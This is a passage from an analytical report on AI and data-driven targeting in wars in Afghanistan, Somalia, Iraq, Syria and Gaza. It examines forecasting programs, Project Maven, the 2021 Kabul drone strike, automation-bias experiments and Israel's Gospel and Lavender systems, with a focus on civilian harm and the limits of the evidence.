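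Like Raven Sentry, an earlier American forecasting program called ICEWS had a reported success rate of 70%. ICEWS predicts political crises partly from news reports. Koch (2018), in *Les données de la guerre. Big Data et algorithmes à usage militaire*, objects that the publications reporting this figure gave no evidence for it and did not name the conflicts that the program had predicted. He also points out that governments often control the news. In Tunisia before the 2011 revolution, for example, the media portrayed a stable country to reassure foreign investors. Raven Sentry had the advantage of also using satellite images and attack records, but any part of it that relied on news would have had the least information about districts where reporters could not go.

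The Taliban captured nearly all of Afghanistan's provincial capitals in August 2021, the forecasting system's last month. This is weak evidence about the quality of the forecasts, since the Afghan army collapsed for many other reasons. But a warning is useful only if soldiers are able and willing to defend the threatened town.

### Forecasting places and identifying people

A false alarm about a place usually does less harm than a false alarm about a person, because it does not identify anyone for soldiers to arrest or kill. If Raven Sentry was wrong about a town, analysts wasted some time, and a drone monitored a quiet road while insurgents perhaps attacked elsewhere. Residents might also have faced more checkpoints and searches.

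Scoring people by their behaviour can wrongly link them to insurgents even when the data are correct. Koch gives the hypothetical example of an Iraqi man who has no sympathy for the Islamic State but whose brother fights for it. The two have not spoken for some time, but when their mother dies, they call each other often and meet to arrange the funeral. A program that looks for changes in contact with known fighters would then place the man in a terrorist network.

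However, the danger of a forecast depends on how an army uses it. Like Raven Sentry, the Hamlet Evaluation System in Vietnam graded places, and planners used its grades to help decide where to drop bombs. Raven Sentry's warnings were safer because they prompted analysts to collect more intelligence. They would have been more dangerous if soldiers had treated everyone in a threatened town as a likely attacker.

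### Nexus 7 and the shortage of data about Afghans

A decade before Raven Sentry reached 70%, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried a more ambitious project, the classified Nexus 7 program, which combined many sources of data to measure how stable different parts of Afghanistan were and what the population thought. Defense One's *DARPA intell program sent to Afghanistan to spy* (2011), summarising a report in *Wired*, says that DARPA officials saw the program as a chance to move beyond long-range research. Some intelligence staff thought it duplicated other work, had mediocre code and would not help to stop the Taliban.

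The people working on Nexus 7 found little usable data about the population and fell back on indirect measures, such as the price of fruit in local markets. Fruit spoils quickly, so it becomes scarce and expensive when fighting closes a road or drivers demand more money to use it. But prices also change with the harvest, the cost of fuel and delays at the border. Even a perfect measure of road safety would not show whether a shopkeeper wanted the government to win, since a road might be safe because the Taliban control it.

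Data was scarcest in the places that mattered most. In a 2011 survey of men in five provinces where the Taliban were strong, only 48% owned a mobile phone, and the average respondent had less than 90 minutes of electricity a day. Phone records would have left out about half of these men, and social media probably almost all of them. Koch criticises Social Radar, another American program of the period, for a similar reason. It was supposed to predict unrest from people's emotions online, but he says the Arab uprisings of 2011 began in poor inland regions and were already under way when they appeared on social networks.

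### Asking Afghans whom they supported

Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013) conducted that survey for *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, to study how harm from each side changed people's support for the Taliban and for the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led foreign force. The details and estimates below come from a working paper with the same title (Lyall, Imai and Blair 2011) and may differ slightly from the published ones.

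An Afghan research company interviewed 2,754 men in 204 villages in January and February 2011. The researchers had randomly chosen five of the 13 provinces with Pashtun majorities, then districts, villages and households within them. Pashtuns are the ethnic group from which the Taliban drew most of their members. About 89% of the men approached took part.

Asking these men directly whom they supported would have been dangerous and probably useless. On average, three other people were present at each interview, and the company had negotiated access to the villages with elders, militia commanders and Taliban leaders. The researchers therefore used an endorsement experiment. Each man gave his opinion of four reforms, including a plan to build new prisons and train more judges. A random third heard the plan with no backer named, another third heard that the Taliban proposed it, and the rest heard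 that foreign forces did. Both sides really had endorsed all four reforms.

Some men hear that the Taliban propose a plan, and others hear the same plan with no name attached. If the first group likes the plan more, the difference measures support for the Taliban. Nobody listening can work out a particular man's loyalties, because he hears only one version and his answer may only reflect his view of prisons. The researchers then combined the four answers in a statistical model and measured support in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical difference between respondents' views on reform.

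Interviewers did ask directly about harm, which included injury and damage to property. Of the men interviewed, 37% said that they or their families had suffered harm in the past year that they blamed on ISAF, and 33% reported harm they blamed on the Taliban. Harm blamed on ISAF was associated with different attitudes from harm blamed on the Taliban.

| Who caused the harm | Support for the Taliban | Support for ISAF |
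|---|---|---|
| ISAF | Much higher | Much lower |
| The Taliban | Slightly lower | No clear change |

Foreign forces lost support to the Taliban when they harmed people, but gained none when the Taliban harmed people. The gap between these two effects was 0.42 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.81, so its size is uncertain. Lyall and colleagues attribute the gap to intergroup bias. People tend to excuse harm by their own group as forced by circumstances, but see harm by outsiders as proof of bad character.

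ISAF's mistakes also seem to have hurt it most among people it might have won over. Harm by ISAF did not raise support for the Taliban in tribes that already sided with them, where support was high to begin with. Among other Pashtuns, it raised support for the Taliban sharply, and the difference between the two groups was about 0.6 standard deviations.

These results fit only partly with the studies of tips, which found that residents informed more after insurgents harmed civilians, but both findings can be true. A farmer may report a roadside bomb because it could kill his children, without coming to like the foreign soldiers who remove it. An army may receive more tips without becoming more popular, and a program that counted tips as a sign of support would then overestimate that support.

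### How far to trust the survey

The main difficulty is that harm was not randomly assigned. In *Hearts and Minds in Afghanistan*, a summary of the research, Hanson points out that cause and effect could run the other way. Foreign forces might have fought mostly in villages that already supported the Taliban. People might also blame whichever side they already disliked, which would produce the same pattern even if harm changed nobody's mind. Hanson thinks the researchers provide substantial evidence against these explanations, though their method cannot rule them out. The survey also left out women and large towns.

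Survey respondents and ISAF seem to have disagreed about who was to blame for harming civilians. ISAF attributed 89% of the incidents that killed or wounded civilians in 2010 to the Taliban, but slightly more respondents reported harm from ISAF than from the Taliban. This is partly because the survey counted damaged property, which ISAF's records left out. ISAF also relied on reports from soldiers who often struggled to investigate. But some Afghans probably blamed ISAF for Taliban bombs, reasoning that the insurgents would not have planted them if foreign soldiers had stayed away.

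This disagreement is a serious problem for programs like Nexus 7. The researchers found no consistent relationship between the number of recorded attacks near a village and its residents' attitudes. ISAF's records of civilian casualties predicted attitudes no better. Residents' own accounts of what had happened to them were a better predictor. A program trained on military records could therefore describe the violence in a district in detail and still be wrong about whom its residents supported.

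Respondents also thought the Taliban took more care than ISAF to avoid harming civilians. On a scale from 0 (never) to 3 (always), the Taliban scored an average of 1.92 and ISAF 0.56, although the Taliban had killed an estimated 2,080 civilians in 2010 and ISAF 440. More precise strikes might not have changed that reputation quickly, but they could still have helped, because harm appeared to affect the attitudes of people who had suffered it more than those of people who had only heard about it happening nearby. That difference was not statistically significant.

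Soldiers' actions afterwards may also have mattered. ISAF sometimes visited people it had harmed and paid them, typically about $2,500. Among these people, the shift towards the Taliban almost disappeared. But ISAF had approached only 16% of those who said it had harmed them, while the Taliban had approached over 60% of those who said the Taliban had harmed them. ISAF was also less likely to return to villages where it expected armed resistance, so the people it paid may have been the easiest to win back.

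### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

By the last days of the war, American forces controlled only Kabul's airport, where they were evacuating people, and could not patrol or conduct surveys. On 26 August, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at an airport gate. Three days later, an American drone killed ten civilians in a Kabul courtyard because the people watching its video had mistaken an aid worker for another bomber.

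American forces had expected an attack. General Kenneth McKenzie, their commander in the region, explained the decision to strike in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, most of them from intercepted signals. Some of the reports conflicted, but several said that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul. Up to six drones were watching a compound that the Americans linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla pulled up, and they followed the car for eight hours.

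| Time | What the drones showed | How the Americans interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| 8:52 am | The car stopped at the compound, and a man there handed over a bag | A link to ISIS-K |
| 11:19 am | Three men unloaded bags and jugs at another compound | A possible match with a report that an ISIS-K leader was delivering supplies |
| 2:00 to 3:47 pm | Men loaded the car at the same place | Explosives |
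| 4:51 pm | The car backed into a courtyard 3 kilometres from the airport, and a man walked up to it | A threat that could reach the airport in moments, and a co-conspirator |

The missile hit two minutes later. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation. The men had unloaded and loaded the car at the site of its office. According to *The New York Times*, the containers held water that Ahmadi was taking home. Responding to the official review, the ACLU, which represented the aid organisation, said the strike killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, including seven children.

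McKenzie maintained that the first compound was connected to ISIS-K. If so, the original intelligence may have been right and the conclusion about Ahmadi still wrong. Similarly, Ahmad Zaidan had real contacts with al-Qaeda but was probably not a member.

### What the official review found

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes his conclusion that the strike resulted from "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns." Confirmation bias is the tendency to treat new evidence as support for what one already believes.

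A hypothetical calculation shows how eight hours of video could make the Americans more certain without giving them better evidence. Suppose analysts think there is a 50% chance that a driver is a bomber, and then see him collect a bag, unload jugs and load containers. If an aid worker is just as likely to do these things as a bomber, their estimate should stay at 50% however long they watch. But if they treat each action as twice as likely to come from a bomber, the odds double three times and their estimate rises to 89%.

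McKenzie said the attack "was not a rushed strike," but also that his forces had no time to develop a pattern of life. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) explains that analysts normally spend days or longer on this. Several days of video might have shown Ahmadi driving to the same office every morning. Someone who knew the neighbourhood could have identified the office much faster, but the Americans had lost their sources on the ground when they withdrew to the airport. This was an extreme case of information starvation, in which they had plenty of sensors but almost no contact with residents.

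The strike team also believed that no civilians were nearby. Said's investigators found signs of at least one child in video from two minutes before the launch, though he said the child was not "100 percent obvious" even to people who were looking. He recommended new procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information during operations, and a review of how teams check for civilians. Roll Call reports that he said the team's belief was "not unreasonable" but "turned out to be incorrect", and that he did not recommend punishing anyone.

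That judgement depends partly on the targeting rules. The Americans acted in self-defence, and the rules required "reasonable certainty" that the car was a threat. McKenzie expected that later strikes in Afghanistan would have to meet a higher standard. A stricter rule might have saved Ahmadi, but it would also have made a real bomber more likely to reach the airport, where one had killed more than 100 people three days earlier.

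The military at first considered the strike a success. Its team had reported a second explosion, which seemed to prove that the car was carrying a bomb, but investigators later concluded that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car. Central Command acknowledged possible civilian casualties about six hours after the strike. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) says that the military knew of civilian casualties by 2 a.m. the next day, but the Defense Department did not officially acknowledge the deaths until mid-September. By then, reporters had investigated Ahmadi's day and found strong evidence that he was innocent.

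Without that publicity, military records might still list his movements as those of a confirmed bomber. A program trained on such records would be more likely to flag another aid worker who drove the same route, and the flag would count as correct in a test against the same records.

The strike shows which of the analysts' mistakes image recognition might prevent. A program that marked people in video might have spotted the child in time to stop the launch. It could also have labelled the car, bags and jugs correctly, but the analysts had already seen those and were wrong about why Ahmadi was carrying the bags and jugs. One strike cannot show how often human analysts make such mistakes, though misidentification also caused civilian deaths in other American strikes.

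## Somalia, Iraq and Syria: image recognition under Project Maven

By 2017, American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The Pentagon responded with Project Maven, which trains software to find vehicles, people and buildings in the video. Maven's image recognition only shows what kind of object is in view and where it is, whereas SKYNET scored people by their behaviour.

The journalist Katrina Manson reports in her 2026 book *Project Maven* that the software reached American forces in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Manson's findings to investigate whether the software had already affected civilian deaths. Shabibi carried out the investigation for Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm.

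### How a detection reaches a commander

Maven's first models learned to recognise objects from thousands of hours of drone footage of Somalia. In each new frame, the program draws a labelled box around anything that resembles its examples. It scores each match, and engineers choose how high the score must be for a box to appear on the screen. A lower threshold catches more of the vehicles but also marks more rocks and shadows as vehicles. Software can also follow a car along a road by linking the boxes from one frame to the next.

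Google was the Pentagon's first technology partner, but it left in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir took its place. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines the detections with radar, satellite images and written reports in a single display. Officers use it to examine possible targets and pass them to a commander, who decides whether to strike. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the system reportedly got information to senior American commanders in minutes during the 2026 war with Iran, rather than the hours or days it used to take.

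None of these steps reveals who is in a vehicle. The roof hides the passengers from a drone overhead, and even a clear view of them would not show whose side they are on. A record of where the vehicle has been may help, but a vehicle that stopped at a militant's house could belong to another militant, a relative or a repairman.

### The Barisha strike

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. They aimed most of their surveillance at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of the investigation.

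The vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm.

The software correctly detected a vehicle, but it would have drawn the same box around a car full of fighters, so the detection gave the commander no reason to think these men were fighters. The judgment that they were a threat must have been based on something else, such as the car's movements and its distance from the raid.

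The detection did draw attention to a car that nobody had been considering. Suppose an area has 100 vehicles, two of which carry fighters. Observers who notice half the vehicles will, on average, see one with fighters and 49 with civilians. Software that detects all 100 adds one more with fighters and 49 more with civilians. Unless the commander has a good way to tell fighters from civilians, finding more vehicles exposes more civilians to a mistaken strike.

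It is unclear what else the commander knew. The military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after the American broadcaster NPR investigated, but never released the results.

### How accurate the detections are

Published figures for Maven's accuracy are scarce, and most of them are low. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the joint investigation, cites Manson's book as reporting that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. In February 2024, Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, and Maven about 60%. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (March 2026) reported that accuracy could still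 drop below 30% in deserts like that of western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. Snow, dense foliage and decoys also cause problems.

Image recognition is much more accurate on easier tasks. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski 2022) mentions Chinese software that reportedly identified American military aircraft on runways with 92% accuracy. A runway is a plain background, and few civilian objects look like fighter jets.

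Like Raven Sentry's 70%, these figures are hard to interpret without knowing whether "accuracy" means recall or precision. Either kind of error can be dangerous, because a false detection may send a missile towards something harmless and a missed person may lead a crew to believe that nobody is near the target.

The comparison with soldiers also says little about counterinsurgency, because insurgents seldom have tanks. They drive the same pickups and motorcycles as their neighbours.

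Officials have more often praised Maven for its speed. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that "the benefit that you get from algorithms is speed." Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then led the agency that runs Maven's image recognition, said in 2025 that it could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. He also said that a team of 20 people using Maven and Palantir's display had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions in an hour, they could spend an average of 72 seconds on each.

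### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Strike records from Somalia allow a rough check of Maven's effects on civilians. The United States has attacked al-Shabaab and other insurgents there since 2007, mostly from the air, and Airwars has tried to record every strike. The joint investigation compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Its counts include strikes that others attributed to the US military but the military never acknowledged.

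| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The second period includes an April 2018 drone strike at El Buur that killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, a 22-year-old woman, and her four-year-old daughter (The Nation, *The US Military Ignores and Neglects the Civilian Victims*).

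About two-thirds of the increase in civilian deaths came from more frequent strikes, and the rest came from more deaths per strike. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than in the first period. The actual increase was 54.

The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be due to chance. About 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians in the earlier period, and about 31 of 153 (just over one in five) did in the later one. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a difference at least this large would still appear about 28% of the time, well above the 5% threshold researchers usually use. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17. Airwars would have needed almost 600 strikes in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting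 a real change of this size. The harmful strikes did not become deadlier either, with between two and three deaths per harmful strike in both periods.

A large improvement is also unlikely, because halving the share of harmful strikes would have lowered it by 7 points, which is outside the same interval. A Palantir spokesperson told the investigators that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war," but the investigation found no evidence that it had reduced harm in Somalia. Maven might have reduced harm only if something else was increasing it at the same time.

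The counts are uncertain. The Intercept (2020) explains that Airwars rates a claim of civilian harm as "fair" if it has at least two credible sources, often with names, photographs or video. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* counts only fair and confirmed claims and gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths for the campaign since 2007. The two periods in the comparison total 104 deaths, so they probably include some with weaker evidence. If journalists paid more attention to Somalia as the strikes increased, a larger share of deaths may also have been reported in the second period.

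### Looser rules and secret records

Other policy changes were probably increasing harm. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities." Until then, officers had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration loosened these rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. It also made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could have led to more strikes or more mistakes even without the software.

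The rise in strikes also seems to have begun before Maven arrived. The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, cites Airwars data showing 19 strikes in 2016, so most of the 64 strikes in the first period probably took place in 2017, some of them under the looser rules.

Later figures also suggest that a president's policy affects the number of strikes more than the software does. The first Trump administration carried out 63 strikes in 2019 alone. According to Common Dreams, the Biden administration carried out 51 in four years, even as the military expanded its use of Maven.

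Researchers could separate the effect of the software from that of the rules by comparing strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. But the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven, and in at least one case the military said it did not know whether Maven had been used.

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Moore said that month that machine learning had helped identify the targets. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. When Airwars and *The Independent* asked whether AI was to blame, a spokesperson said there was no indication that anyone had used it, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

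If the car was the right target, al-Rawi's death was collateral harm, and better recognition of cars would not have prevented it, though software that detected a man beside the car might have.

### Using the software to protect civilians

Lewis and Ilachinski make the most thorough case for using AI in this way. They work at CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military and has analysed about 2,000 incidents of harm to civilians in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia, Yemen and elsewhere.

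Between 2006 and 2008, foreign forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian casualties, but the number of incidents kept rising. CNA found that in about half of the cases, soldiers had mistaken the civilians for insurgents, whereas commanders had assumed that civilians were dying because they were near real insurgents. More precise bombs cannot help in cases of mistaken identity, because the soldiers are aiming at the civilians.

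Some of these mistakes come from misreading how people look or behave. In others, the military correctly identifies an insurgent but then loses track of him and follows someone else. Collateral harm also has several causes. In most of the cases CNA reviewed, the attackers had not expected to harm anyone nearby. Lewis and Ilachinski propose software for several of these problems.

| How civilians come to harm | What software could do |
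|---|---|
| A drone crew loses an insurgent's car and follows a civilian's car instead | Warn the crew that the car no longer matches the original one |
| Someone walks or drives into the area just before the strike | Watch the surroundings and alert the crew |
| The site has changed since planners estimated the likely harm | Compare old and new images and point out changes, such as more cars outside a house |
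| The crew overlooks a red cross or red crescent on a building | Recognise the symbol and alert the crew |

Image recognition is much better suited to these proposals than to the search for insurgents, because the software does not have to determine anyone's loyalties. To warn a crew that a person has walked into view, it only has to detect the person. Drone operators also often zoom in on the target just before a strike and lose sight of everything around it. Forces in Afghanistan learned to zoom out again before deciding to attack, but the software could monitor the wider view the whole time.

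Mistakes would also do less harm. Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 planned strikes, a passer-by enters the area without the crew noticing. Software that detected only 60% of these people would still warn the crew 30 times. If it also gave false alarms in 10% of the other 950 strikes, the crew would have to look again unnecessarily 95 times. Sparing the people in the other 30 cases would be worth those delays, unless soldiers on the ground were under fire and could not wait. A program that identified insurgents with the same error rates would be a terrible basis for choosing whom to strike.

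Comparing old and new images could also help outside counterinsurgency. In 2026, during the conventional war with Iran, a strike hit a school in Minab. Reports attributed the error to outdated data, and comparing images might catch errors of that kind.

Lewis and Ilachinski describe what such tools could do but did not test them in combat. The tools would also help less when soldiers misidentify civilians because of their behaviour. In one case, a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road and suspected they were burying a bomb. The crew did not have to shoot at once, so they flew to a different angle and saw that the two were children. Software might have recognised the children sooner, but if the two had been adults, the crew could not have used it to find out why they were digging.

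Some of the improvements described in CNA's research needed no AI. At some checkpoints, soldiers used green lasers to warn drivers to stop. Drivers took green to mean go, and soldiers fired on them when they kept coming. In Afghanistan, the military changed its guidance on air strikes and checkpoints after CNA analysed what was going wrong, and civilian harm fell by 20% within a year.

The obstacle may be a lack of will more than a lack of technology. Lewis and Ilachinski saw no military trying to acquire equipment specifically to protect civilians. Even precision weapons, which armies often say protect civilians, were bought to hit military targets more effectively.

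### How far people trust the software

Whether software is choosing targets or warning about civilians, a person still has to decide what to do with its output. That person can err by relying on the software more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias) or by rejecting its advice despite good evidence that it is reliable (algorithm aversion).

Errors by identification systems and by the people using them have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles, together with human errors, led to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the combat system of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

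In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people follow advice of this kind. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and gave them 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

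Participants who knew the least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with moderate knowledge and 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But following advice is only a mistake if the advice is wrong or the person had good reason to trust their own judgement. The participants had identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so many of them were unlikely to do much worse by following the advice.

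Kahn and Horowitz, with Laura Resnick Samotin, repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer that the AI had suggested 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

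That is encouraging, though training may not be the reason. The cadets had also done much better than the public on the practice task, getting 77% correct. The researchers adjusted for this, but the public took the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than excessive trust. This figure is doubtful. According to the paper, it covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But the 516 rounds counted for the cadets are nearly all of the easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice, so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with them. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice.

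An Israeli experiment came closer to real targeting decisions. It tested 2,015 military personnel on a replica of a targeting system in use, according to the abstract in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky, who ran the experiment with two colleagues, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap was largest when a strike was likely to cause heavy collateral harm, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

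This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically approve whatever a machine suggests. It does not show that they distinguish good suggestions from bad ones, because the experiment measured their willingness to approve strikes. The participants also knew that nobody would die. The brief checks reported for Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, suggest that soldiers working through a long list of targets during a war may behave differently.

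In an Australian study, participants had to decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled the objects on the screen. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the labels made no significant difference in simple scenes where participants trusted their own eyes. Labels might matter more to a drone crew that has been watching small, blurry figures for hours, but these experiments did not show that.

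Shereshevsky considers the speed of target production a greater danger than automation bias. Soldiers may attack lawful targets but do not have to, and in the past they often lacked the capacity to attack them all. In one of Shereshevsky's examples, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day. Commanders could then cause far more destruction without breaking any law or acting on a wrong identification. Shereshevsky offers this as a theoretical argument. The figures from Somalia are consistent with it, since most of the extra deaths came from an increase in strikes, but the looser rules could also explain that increase.

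### More strikes and fewer records since 2025

American strikes in Somalia have since become much more frequent. In 2025 they passed the previous annual record of 63, and *Trump Is Already Outpacing His First-Term Record Number of Airstrikes on Somalia* (Osman, 2026) reported in July 2026 that they had passed 63 again that year. *At Least 12 Somali Civilians* (Wilkins) reported that suspected American strikes at Jamaame, in southern Somalia, killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children. It is not publicly known whether Maven helped select the targets.

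The effects of the strikes have also become harder to check. In 2025, US Africa Command, which runs the campaign, stopped publishing casualty estimates for individual strikes. The Pentagon still sends Congress an annual report on civilian harm, and the latest one acknowledges that two strikes in Yemen killed more than 140 civilians (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). But *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a database of records, and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. CNA needed detailed records of past incidents to discover that half of the Afghan cases were misidentifications. Without such records, the military will find it harder to tell whether its software is making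 the same mistakes.

None of this evidence measures how Maven affected residents' willingness to help American forces or their allies. If Somalis respond as Iraqis did, more civilian deaths would mean fewer tips. The military's response to those deaths may also matter, as ISAF's payments to Afghans suggested. In Somalia, the military has confirmed five civilian deaths, compared with Airwars' minimum of 91. In Iraq, al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence that did not explain how he had died, and his brother said the American military had paid them nothing.

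## Gaza: machine-generated lists of suspected fighters

On 7 October 2023, fighters from Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, broke out of the Gaza Strip, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israel responded with air strikes and a ground invasion. According to Israeli intelligence officers, its forces used two AI systems to help choose targets: the Gospel for buildings and equipment, and Lavender for people.

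Hamas was an unusual insurgent group. It had ruled Gaza since 2007, and *How Israel's War in Gaza (Partially) Rehabilitated Counterinsurgency Theory* (Cohen 2026) describes it as a full-fledged army with more than 30,000 operatives in brigades and battalions. But its members lived among about 2.3 million people and moved through tunnels beneath their homes, so Israel still had to identify them.

### The Gospel

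The Gospel searches surveillance data and recommends sites to bomb, including the homes of suspected fighters, according to *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call. An analyst then decides whether to pass the recommendation on. The Israeli military has confirmed that it uses the system to "produce targets at a fast pace."

This removed a practical limit on bombing. Intelligence officers told the magazine that in earlier wars the air force ran out of targets of military value within weeks. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said that Israel had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that the new system produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war. In the first 35 days after 7 October, Israel struck 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, compared with 100 to 120 a day in the 2014 war.

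OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the total had passed 22,000 by mid-December 2023. The military said the Gospel helped it find fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Even if each strike killed fewer civilians on average, quadrupling the number of strikes could have increased total civilian deaths.

The Gospel may also have learned from one-sided data. After the 2021 war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank, reported that the system had plenty of data on targets but lacked data on sites that were not targets, because analysts had thrown away the intelligence on sites they rejected. A program needs examples of both to learn to tell a weapons store from an ordinary warehouse.

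### How Lavender scored people

Lavender became public in April 2024 through Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*, which drew on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. All had served in the war and had themselves used AI to generate targets.

The officers said that in earlier wars Israel bombed the homes of senior commanders only, and that an officer first had to build a case against each man. After 7 October, the military decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who most of them were.

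Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Its developers trained it on data about known members of the two armed groups, and it then looked for people with similar characteristics. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the system listed 37,000 people.

Abraham does not list the characteristics Lavender used. But a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, recommends building a similar machine and gives examples such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. War makes the last two much less informative. By late November 2023, 1.7 million people in Gaza had fled their homes, and many had lost their phones or given them to relatives.

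About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender's assessment of a person's links to Hamas was correct in 90% of cases. The military then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly listening for whether the target's voice was a man's, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days.

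This check could catch a woman listed by mistake but not a man. According to B., the most common error occurred when a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, older brother or someone else, and the military then bombed that person at home.

B. nevertheless defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical method far more than a soldier whose friend had just been killed. His argument is reasonable, since grief and anger can also lead analysts to see fighters where there are none. To test it, the military would need to compare Lavender's error rate with that of analysts working by hand under the same pressure, and it has published no such comparison. The officers' account differs from the Israeli experiment on human review, in which personnel were warier of software than of human intelligence.

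### What the military denies

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of this account. In a written reply to *The Guardian*, they denied having any AI system that picks out "terrorist operatives" or predicts who might be one.

| Officers' account | Military's reply |
|---|---|
| Lavender scored people and produced lists of targets | It is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of people eligible for attack |
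| Officers checked little more than the target's sex | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Commanders set a fixed number of acceptable civilian deaths for junior targets | Officers assess each strike individually |
| The air force used unguided bombs on junior targets | The clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided, and aircraft systems make unguided bombs accurate |

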